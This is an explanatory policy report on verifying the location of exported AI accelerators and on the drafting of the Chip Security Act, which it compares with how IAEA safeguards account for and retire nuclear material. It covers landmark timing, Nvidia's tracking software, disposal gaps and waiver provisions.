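The B200 and V100 trials used almost the same number of landmarks, but the B200 result was six times as precise because its nearest landmark was closer. That landmark answered the B200's host in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the host within 79 km of it, while the best limit for the V100 was 298 km. Alpay and Alpay also had to discard a 169th landmark from the B200 trial because its response time was physically impossible, apparently because somebody had registered it in the wrong place. A verifier would need to be sure where its own landmarks are, because one wrong entry could make a smuggled chip appear to be in a permitted location.

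This trial supports the claim that timing can place a machine in the right country. It is weaker evidence that timing can catch smugglers, because the landmarks timed the host computer's network replies rather than a signed answer from the accelerator, and nobody was trying to cheat. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for a harder test. Lucid, which develops verification technology, will build the system, and a government-funded institute will attack it without showing Lucid the test plan. One goal is to detect when someone moves GPUs without permission. The partners have agreed to publish negative results too.

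Cost estimates have risen but are still low. In 2024 IAPS thought that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the $12.5 million pays for 500 landmarks at $25,000 each. That amount is about half the estimated cost of inspecting 1,000 data centres twice a year, and the landmarks could check chips every day.

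### Nvidia's own location software

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia had privately demonstrated similar software, which could indicate which country a chip was in, but had not yet released it. Customers would choose whether to install it. The software uses the chips' confidential-computing features and times their communication with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* adds that its accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based location services. Avellar and Grunewald say it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

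Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as Fleet Intelligence. The company told Tom's Hardware the same month that it would help data-centre operators monitor the "health, integrity, and inventory" of their GPUs, and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate a chip's country, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

These reports don't say how many customers have installed the software. An honest company can use it to check whether its own staff are moving chips, but because it is voluntary, a front company has no reason to turn it on. The software would be more useful against smuggling if Nvidia made it a condition of sale in places such as Malaysia and followed up on every customer whose chips never reported. Google already tracks its own AI chips for security, two people told Reuters. That shows large-scale tracking is practical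 when the owner wants it, which is easier than tracking chips whose owner doesn't.

### When a chip doesn't answer

A chip can respond to a location check only if it is working, switched on and connected to a network. It cannot respond from a shipping container or a warehouse, where diversion usually happens. Some military and other sensitive data centres also keep their machines off the internet. Smuggled chips already in China presumably will not respond either, because their owners won't install the software.

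The verifier therefore needs a rule for chips that don't respond. A seller could, for example, require every chip to answer within 30 days of delivery and once a week after that. Had that rule applied to the alleged Super Micro diversion of spring 2025, the verifier would have known by about mid-June that thousands of chips sold to one customer were overdue, two months before the company's own count. The customer could still have claimed that the servers were in boxes awaiting installation, so the seller would have needed the right to pick some of them and have them switched on.

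A single silent chip means much less, because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million chips would go silent each year through ordinary failure, or about 12 a day, not counting maintenance and network faults. Investigators would do better to look for customers with unusually many silent chips than to investigate each one.

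Besides site visits, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. BIS would choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office by an established courier. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. BIS could lend the owner a replacement while staff checked the original. The requests would inconvenience owners and embassies, but unlike signal timing, they would also work for broken or disconnected chips.

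Retired chips are the hardest case. Signal delay cannot confirm that an owner has destroyed or permanently disabled a chip, because the chip would also stop responding if the owner sold it to someone who keeps it offline. The method would expose a false claim of destruction only if the chip later responded to a landmark.

Physical trackers work in transit and don't need the chip to be switched on, so they can cover part of the journey that delay checks miss. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, sometimes in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. But batteries run down, and a tracker in the packaging stays behind when smugglers repack the goods, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Trackers are therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious order than to following millions of chips.

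### The dispute over requiring it

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to verify where their advanced chips are, by signal-delay checks or other means. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill and in March 2026 called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia never put this in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)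 reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation isn't strong evidence by itself. But his account fits what Nvidia has built, and the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop" (*The Chip Security Act*). The basic method also seems feasible for Nvidia because the company has already demonstrated it.

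The objection that the technology is untested is much fairer. No public trial has shown how often the system would wrongly flag honest owners or miss determined smugglers across millions of chips. The trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before any mandate, which the CAIS Action Fund calls a "Catch-22" because nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. A sensible compromise would be to start with new chips sold to high-risk countries and, at first, use failed checks only to decide whom to investigate. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that deployment could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years.

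The second point of disagreement is security. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that hackers could exploit a flaw in the mechanism to locate, or even disable, chips used by the US military or in critical infrastructure. He compares the mechanism to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. A researcher found a serious flaw in the device the following year, and it was never widely adopted.

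The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill does not require a kill switch, and that location software would not read a customer's data or interfere with the chip's work. The Clipper comparison seems weak for a program that only signs random numbers. The chips can already prove their identity remotely, and Intel (2026) sells a service that checks these proofs from H100s and B200s. Any new firmware can introduce bugs, but the location software would be a small addition to a feature customers already use.

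O'Grady's objection is stronger if location checks lead to something more intrusive. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a bill in the new year requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. That is fairly close to the remote control that critics fear, and a flaw in such a system could shut down legitimate data centres.

O'Grady also says that the mechanism would need extra components and use more power. This is probably wrong for the basic version, which IAPS expects to work through a firmware update, but it may be right for a version meant to withstand a government with a laboratory. Supporters can't promise both the low cost of software and the security of new hardware. O'Grady's stronger objection is that location doesn't reveal who controls a chip. The signal delay from a server in Singapore would be the same whether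 the server belonged to Google or to a Chinese shell company.

On privacy, the CAIS Action Fund argues that a chip's location to within about 50 miles reveals less than the temperature and power data that operators already collect. It also says the companies would hold the data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The privacy argument is reasonable for a single chip, but the combined data would be more sensitive because it could show roughly how many accelerators a customer has in each city. IAPS lists detecting large clusters as one possible use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests disclosing less by having the chip measure its own distance from landmarks and report only that it is in a permitted area.

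Foreign customers may not find these assurances convincing. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking, and Nvidia publicly denied that its products had backdoors or kill switches. Transformer reports that Nvidia worries about losing overseas buyers' trust, and some critics think a mandate would help Huawei, though Huawei's chips still lagged well behind in quality and supply. The CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, because the United States could safely approve more exports if it knew where the chips went. However, BIS could require location checks and still refuse the export licences.

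## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of AI chips to confirm that the chips have not gone to China or another forbidden destination. One way to do this is to time a chip's replies. Depending on what the Commerce Department decides, a company might instead rely on site visits or a formal statement that it can account for all its chips.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that a senior House Republican released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December and that the House could vote on it that week. The Business Times, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*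 (2026), confirms that the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and reports that Congress was on track to pass it within days. On 9 December, the defence bill still had to pass both chambers and be signed by the president.

The same package includes two other chip bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and give them 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

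Press reports describe the final wording of the Chip Security Act only in outline. Shepardson and Freifeld mention new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Faisal, writing four days before the release, refers to "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests companies could still use something other than location checks. The most detailed recent version is an amendment from June 2026, but negotiators may have changed any of its provisions since then.

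### From location checks to a list of options

The bill was much simpler at first. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every controlled chip before export. A week later, four Republicans and four Democrats introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

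Within two months, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) listed on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to location checks. An amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published in August still called for a mechanism that "permits location verification" but extended the deadline to a year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. The committee's version evidently included the alternatives again, because the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for it, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment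 to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the defence bill.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required mechanism | Location verification | One or more from a list, as Commerce decides |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Record of chips abroad | Optional | Optional |
| Who must supply data for the record | Licence holders | Anyone from the designer to the distributor |
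| Disposal | Absent | A condition of the attestation option |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement |

Supporters' descriptions of the bill have not always reflected these changes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Huizenga describing the bill as "scaling up best security practices", a fair summary of the later versions. It also quotes his colleague John Moolenaar crediting the bill with "implementing location verification". Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying in December that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text would let Commerce require such tagging or accept an annual count instead.

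### Which chips and which methods

The June text covers chips and computers already under the AI export codes, including 3A090 and 4A090, and products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and anything that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. Commerce would have to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data-centre products.

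The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad when the rule takes effect would apparently not be covered until their owners moved or sold them. That would leave out millions of chips at first, though their share of all chips abroad would shrink as companies bought new ones.

Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether it has gone illegally to a destination of concern. These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and any others that Commerce names. The amendment gives four kinds of mechanism:

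- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved site;
- periodic attestations by an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks that send a ping through a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

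Commerce chooses among these methods, and its choice can vary by region and by company. For example, it might accept attestations from Microsoft for a data centre in Ireland but require both location checks and audits for an unfamiliar buyer in Malaysia. This flexibility is sensible because the risk of diversion differs greatly between those two customers. But the bill's effect depends mostly on a rule that nobody has written yet. Under the June text, a Commerce Secretary could build a strong tracking system or require only paperwork.

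The focus on countries is a limitation. If a Malaysian company secretly sold its chips to a criminal group in Malaysia, the chips would not have reached a destination of concern, and a ping would show nothing wrong. The May 2025 text at least required licence holders to report credible information that a chip had reached the wrong user. The June text is much better suited to keeping chips from China than to keeping them from terrorists, which was the main concern of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

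### Reports and records

Under the original bill, a licence holder that obtained credible information about diversion or tampering had to tell BIS promptly. The June text lets Commerce decide whether to require reports, but its trigger for a report is better. A company would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still somewhere permitted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A dealer would find it harder to ignore 800 chips that have stopped responding than to avoid obtaining "credible information" by never asking questions.

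Suppose Commerce requires weekly location checks for a Malaysian cloud company that buys 800 B200s, and 40 of the chips stop responding. The exporter might have a month to find out why. If the company shows that 35 are in a repair workshop but can't explain the other five, the exporter would report those five to BIS. An exporter that concealed them would violate the Export Control Reform Act and face the penalties that already apply to illegal exports.

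Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips to provide the necessary information. This provision is the closest the bill comes to a chip registry. It has been in the text since May 2025 and has always been optional. The amendment does not specify serial numbers, how often companies must update the record, or what happens to a chip's entry when it breaks.

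Making the record compulsory would probably improve the bill more than any other small change. Inspectors and landmark servers both need an official list to check against. Commerce may need the record anyway to run the other mechanisms. But it could also let each exporter keep a separate list, and then nobody would notice if two companies claimed the same chip.

### Disposal

The word "disposal" appears once in the June text, in a condition of the attestation option. A company that wants to vouch for its own chips must certify that it keeps "continuous and sufficiently secure" control over them, and that this control covers operating, repairing and disposing of them. The July 2025 draft required only control and operation. Repair and disposal were added during the following year, and they were good additions because a chip can leave a well-guarded data centre as scrap or with a repair technician.

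The amendment does not define disposal. It does not require a company to destroy old chips, have an outsider witness the disposal, or record serial numbers. A company that sends its old chips to a contractor it has vetted might reasonably claim to control their disposal, even if the contractor then resells them. Commerce could set a stricter standard in its rule, but the June text would not require it to.

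The condition about control, repair and disposal may also have a gap. Attestations can come from an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, but the condition refers only to American companies and their subsidiaries. Under a literal reading, a trusted Japanese cloud company could attest that it had all its chips without certifying anything about disposal. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the July 2025 draft allowed only American companies and their subsidiaries to vouch for chips, and the drafters apparently forgot to update the condition when they expanded the list.

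Companies that use audits or location checks would have no explicit duty concerning disposal. They might still have to explain retired chips, because a scrapped chip stops responding to location checks and is missing from the next inventory. If Commerce requires companies to report failed checks, it will have to decide which explanations to accept. An honest owner and a smuggler could both easily say they threw the chip away, and the June text includes no specific guidance for telling them apart.

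### The exemption for chips in the United States

The June text does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, so American companies could still sell retired accelerators to domestic dealers without telling anyone. The requirements would apply only when someone exported the chips, and a smuggler would be unlikely to comply with them.

This gap is serious because the buyers in the Los Angeles, Tampa, Houston and California cases were American companies. The bill would be more useful in a case like Super Micro's, because the Southeast Asian customer's chips would have needed a mechanism from the start.

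The exemption would matter less if Nvidia put the same location software on every chip it made, including those for American customers. Investigators could then at least send location queries to the chips of a dealer they suspected. But the June text wouldn't require Nvidia to do so, or American owners to keep the software running.

Still, there are good reasons for the exemption. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and many would object to the government monitoring equipment they bought legally and never sent abroad. The bill would probably have lost much of its support if it had included them. A narrower rule could apply only to sales of used accelerators and large purchases by unfamiliar dealers, which would cover most suspicious transactions without tracking every chip in the country.

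### Kill switches and geofencing

The May 2025 text required Commerce to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include switching them off remotely. It also called for a study of workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing. The June text omits both, but Commerce would still have to examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

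Huizenga's amendment adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions. Its two examples are a kill switch, which would disable a chip, and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

These clauses are weaker than a ban. Commerce can't cite the act as an order from Congress to require a kill switch, but the amendment preserves the department's other powers under export law, which a future administration could still try to use. Critics who fear remote shutdown therefore have some reason to want an outright ban, though their fear seems to concern possible later rules more than this act.

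### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that the committee's version would create work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS. They would cost an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031.

The CBO's annual figure is very little money for a worldwide tracking system. The inspection programme sketched earlier would cost about $24 million a year, ten times as much. The CBO expects the new staff to write the rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress, but it does not list visiting data centres among their tasks. Unless companies pay for most of the audits, there won't be many.

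The CBO also predicts that "very few additional people and entities" would face penalties under the law, a modest expectation for a bill whose supporters present it as the answer to a billion-dollar smuggling trade. This prediction comes from a budget forecast rather than a study of smuggling, and a good tracking system might deter people without producing many fines.

The CBO estimated only part of the bill's cost to companies. Firms that don't need an export licence but make, sell or transfer advanced chips would have to give Commerce information on request. The CBO expects this to cost them less than $214 million a year in total, the threshold above which federal law classes the cost of such a mandate as large. It left out the cost of the security mechanisms because, under the same law, the conditions of an export licence don't count as mandates. The estimate therefore can't settle the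 argument over how much the bill would burden exporters.

### Arguments about the drafting

FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy, argues that BIS "cannot keep up with diversion on this scale" and that location verification would fill the gap. If so, the deadlines in the June text are long. The dates below assume that negotiators left the deadlines unchanged and the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

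| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports its recommendations to Congress | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| It proposes regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| The final rule and the requirement take effect | One year | End of 2027 |
| Commerce reviews possible improvements | Two years, then yearly for three more years | From the end of 2028 |
| It can make the first improvements compulsory | Two years after the review | Up to the end of 2030 |

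The original 180-day deadline would have fallen in late June 2027. If smugglers kept moving chips at the rate estimated for 2024, about 140,000 a year, another 70,000 or so would reach China in the extra six months. No rule would have stopped all of them, so the delay would account for only some of those chips.

A hasty rule might flag thousands of honest owners, which is the case for taking longer. Commerce has to compare the mechanisms, consult companies and security experts, and work out how to apply the rule in countries whose privacy laws restrict transferring data. A year for this work seems reasonable and may even be optimistic, given how long BIS took to repeal the diffusion rule. The June text sets no consequence for missing a deadline.

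The first rule can use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If a trial in mid-2027 showed that a new kind of location check worked well, Commerce might have to leave it for the later round of improvements. Congress could fix this problem by referring to the date of the final rule instead.

The audit option is also too loose. The June text calls for "periodic" audits or inventories but does not require surprise visits, independent auditors or tests of whether the chips work. The company count and the Commerce inspection in the Super Micro case could both qualify as audits under this wording.

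"Periodic" doesn't have to mean "announced", and Commerce can demand surprise visits in its rule. Unannounced visits abroad need the cooperation of host governments, which Congress can't order. But Congress could at least have required auditors to choose which servers to examine and to switch them on, since neither depends on keeping the date secret.

Chip exporters worry instead that the rule will be too demanding. The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint about untested tracking mandates applies less to the June text than to the original bill, because Commerce could accept audits or attestations where location checks proved unreliable. Commerce also couldn't use the act to impose the requirements on a foundry such as TSMC unless the foundry had designed the chips itself. Other companies don't yet know whether they must comply. If a server maker sells Nvidia's chips to a distributor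 that exports them to a cloud company, the amendment leaves Commerce to decide which of the four is responsible for the checks.

Nvidia has begun to accept some of this burden voluntarily. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits and had previously been optional. If Nvidia can require this of its customers, a similar legal requirement can't be prohibitively expensive for Nvidia, though smaller chip designers may find it harder to meet.

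Exporters might also get easier licences in return. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend ways to loosen export controls on chips with security mechanisms. However, Commerce only has to consider the idea, so exporters would bear the costs of tracking before they knew whether licensing would become easier.

Their strongest protection is the competitiveness waiver. Commerce could waive any requirement of the act if it found that the security mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of untracked foreign chips. The waiver is understandable, because if Huawei sold many good, untracked chips, strict rules for Nvidia could drive customers to Huawei without reducing China's computing power.

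These waiver conditions are demanding as written, and Commerce could not easily meet them because Huawei's chips have lagged so far behind. But the Commerce Secretary would decide whether they were met, after consulting three other departments whose agreement would not be required. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, but under the June text it would have no vote on the waiver, and the waiver would have no end date. An administration that wanted to help Nvidia could therefore suspend the tracking rules indefinitely, and Congress would have to pass another law to restore them.

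## How nuclear and chemical materials are accounted for and destroyed

The June text of the Chip Security Act mentions disposal but doesn't define it. Nuclear and chemical weapons agreements specify what must happen to a material before governments can stop accounting for it. They also require governments to declare what they hold and let international inspectors check. Most countries may keep nuclear material for power stations and research as long as they don't make bombs with it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy every chemical weapon they have.

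### Declaring nuclear material

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms. With small exemptions, they cover all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in a country's peaceful nuclear activities. Full safeguards begin when material pure enough to enrich or make into fuel leaves the plant that produced it, so they don't apply at the mine.

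Each government keeps its own accounts, and the IAEA checks them. The government first reports everything it holds, within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It then reports each month's changes in stock within 30 days of the end of that month. If it suspects a serious loss, it must tell the IAEA without delay.

The accounts divide a country into "material balance areas", such as plants or parts of plants, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and take stock of what is inside. A government can ask for a separate area around a commercially secret process, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and what comes out without needing to see the process itself.

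Before exporting more than a small amount of nuclear material, a government normally gives the IAEA at least two weeks' notice so that inspectors can measure and seal the shipment. The inspectors aren't allowed to delay it.

### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates the expected stock using the same equation as for chips, then takes a physical inventory. The expected stock minus the stock found is "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

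For items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to account for because some material sticks to the inside of pipes and every measurement is slightly wrong. The IAEA therefore expects some MUF for these materials even when nothing has been diverted. Its 2022 glossary gives the typical error (one standard deviation) for several kinds of site.

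| Site | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plant | 0.2% |
| Plutonium fuel factory | 0.5% |
| Plutonium reprocessing plant | 1% |
| Scrap store | 4% |
| Waste store | 25% |

Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and balances its books annually, and the standard deviation of its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1% of that, or 80 kg. If inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can't raise the alarm until MUF exceeds about 130 kg. A diversion would then have to reach about 260 kg before they had a 95% chance of detecting it from the books alone. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

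Waste has by far the largest measurement error, which is a problem because a dishonest operator can exaggerate how much material it has thrown away. Other concealment methods in the glossary include borrowing material from another site for the day of an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, much as the Super Micro defendants allegedly used dummy servers.

### How much matters, and how quickly

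The IAEA bases its safeguards on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% or 125 kg enriched to 20%. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

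Some critics think the significant quantities are much too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting them by a factor of about eight, which would lower the threshold for plutonium to roughly 1 kg. The 260 kg in the reprocessing example is 33 significant quantities under the present definition and would be about 260 under the stricter one. The change would describe the risk more accurately, but it would not improve the measurements.

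The timing of inspections depends on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
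| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

Inspectors have traditionally aimed to check separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium monthly, used fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. If the plutonium or highly enriched uranium is already metal, a well-prepared government could finish making it into weapon parts between two monthly visits. The IAEA has also missed its timeliness goals. In 2000, it fully met them at 85% of the facilities with material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017).

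INFCIRC/153 also limits how much the IAEA can inspect. At a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the annual maximum for routine inspections is

30 × √E person-days

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger. E is in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are ordinary kilograms. A plant with 2,500 kg of plutonium can therefore receive up to 1,500 person-days, or five inspectors working full time. A plant four times as large gets only twice as many. Smaller plants of this type have a ceiling of at least 450 person-days, while an ordinary reactor has a ceiling of 50.

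Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere. They can make some routine visits unannounced, though the IAEA is supposed to tell the government roughly when to expect them, when practical. On routine visits they can go only to agreed points in the plant, and a government can object to a particular inspector. The governments that negotiated these terms wanted to protect their industries from spying and disruption, and they evidently got much of the protection they wanted.

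### When safeguards end

Paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to stop safeguarding material in a country once it determines that one of three things is true:

- the material has been consumed;
- it has been diluted until it is "no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant" to safeguards;
- it has become "practicably irrecoverable".

A government that no longer wants some plutonium still has to account for it until the IAEA agrees that a condition for ending safeguards applies. Safeguards under the agreement also end when material goes abroad and another country takes responsibility for it.

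Consumption is the simplest condition, because a reactor destroys the atoms it splits. Dilution and irrecoverability are matters of degree, and paragraph 11 contains no numbers, so Fattah and Khlebnikov, who both worked for the IAEA, suggested criteria in *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards* for waste that operators measure and discard. A power company may not find it worthwhile to recover plutonium spread thinly through a block of glass, but a government that wants one bomb and has no other source might accept a very high cost.

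The IAEA has applied the test strictly to used fuel. Its advisers concluded in 1988 that used fuel doesn't become practicably irrecoverable even in a sealed repository deep underground, because someone could dig it up.

If material can't practically be recovered for now but meets none of the conditions for ending safeguards, the government and the IAEA must agree on suitable safeguards for it. The accounts have a category called "retained waste" for material that the operator considers unrecoverable for now and keeps in storage. Even after safeguards have formally ended, countries that have accepted an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement available since 1997, must tell the IAEA where they keep or further process the more radioactive kinds of waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

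### Blending down Russian weapons uranium

The most successful disposal of weapons material took place outside the IAEA system. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia took 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. It diluted the uranium into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes how American monitors followed the uranium through four Russian plants. The uranium arrived as weapon parts in sealed containers, which the monitors weren't allowed to open because the shapes of the parts were secret. They checked the seals and paperwork, then measured gamma rays from outside the containers to confirm that the uranium was weapons-grade. Russian workers cut the parts into shavings, and the monitors measured the enrichment again. After the workers burned the shavings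 to an oxide, the monitors put American seals on the canisters of oxide for the journey to the next plant.

There, the Russians turned the oxide into a gas and mixed it with uranium containing 1.5% uranium-235. From 1999, American instruments on the pipes continuously measured the enrichment and flow at the point of mixing. Monitors at the Russian plants had very limited access to these instruments, so the designers kept them simple and easy to repair. Russian monitors also visited American plants to confirm that the fuel was used peacefully.

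The final quantities fit this account. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) reports that the 500 tonnes became more than 14,000 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so each tonne of weapons uranium was diluted with about 27 tonnes of 1.5% uranium. Mixing 90% uranium with 1.5% uranium in that ratio gives about 4.7%, just within the 5% limit for the product.

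Blended-down uranium is unusable for weapons only to someone without an enrichment plant, although the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American nuclear weapons complex, said it can no longer be used for them. Reactor fuel at 4.7% has already had most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, and the IAEA assumes a prepared country could do the rest in 3–12 months. The fuel also fails the dilution condition in paragraph 11, because it is still useful for nuclear activities. Dilution lengthened the time needed to turn the uranium back into weapons material, and burning it in American reactors then disposed of it more permanently.

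Russia had a strong reason to cooperate, since the programme earned it a share of about $8 billion in fuel sales. Oak Ridge Today (2013) counted 359 American monitoring visits since 1995, about 20 a year. But the monitors only verified what happened to the uranium that Russia offered for sale, and could not establish how much it kept.

### The American plutonium programme

The United States has had much less success with its own plutonium. It can't dilute plutonium with a harmless isotope as it can uranium, because nearly every mixture of plutonium isotopes is usable in a weapon. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes, and the United States planned to put its share into mixed-oxide reactor fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium. Chemists can separate plutonium from fresh mixed-oxide fuel fairly easily, but intense radiation makes that far harder once the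 fuel has been in a reactor.

The government cancelled the fuel factory in South Carolina because it was too expensive, and chose a method called "dilute and dispose" instead. *Surplus Plutonium Disposition* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the plan. Workers in New Mexico would convert much of the plutonium to oxide powder, others in South Carolina would dilute it with another material, and trucks would take the mixture back to New Mexico for burial. The National Nuclear Security Administration then managed 57.2 tonnes of surplus plutonium. The GAO considered the plans uncertain because other programmes were competing for the conversion plant.

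In 2016 Vladimir Putin objected to the change, complaining that the United States could dig up the diluted plutonium and recover it, and he suspended the agreement. Russia was also responding to sanctions and NATO's expansion, but the dispute shows how a party can use an ambiguous standard of irreversibility as an excuse to leave an agreement.

The US government approved a plan in 2016 to dilute and bury 6 tonnes of surplus plutonium, and the first shipment reached the repository in December 2022, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2025). In May 2025 President Trump halted the dilute-and-dispose program, except where the government had obligations to South Carolina, and ordered officials to offer surplus plutonium to industry as fuel. That October, Russia withdrew from its 2000 agreement with the United States on disposing of plutonium.

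The Department of Energy (2026) began negotiations with five companies in May 2026 over nearly 20 tonnes of plutonium, or about 2,500 significant quantities. It says the companies must submit security and safeguards plans and will be subject to independent oversight. In September, environmental groups demanded a public review of the plan (nuclear-news, *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026). *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a congressional letter estimating that burying the plutonium would cost $20 billion and processing it for fuel would cost up to $49 billion.

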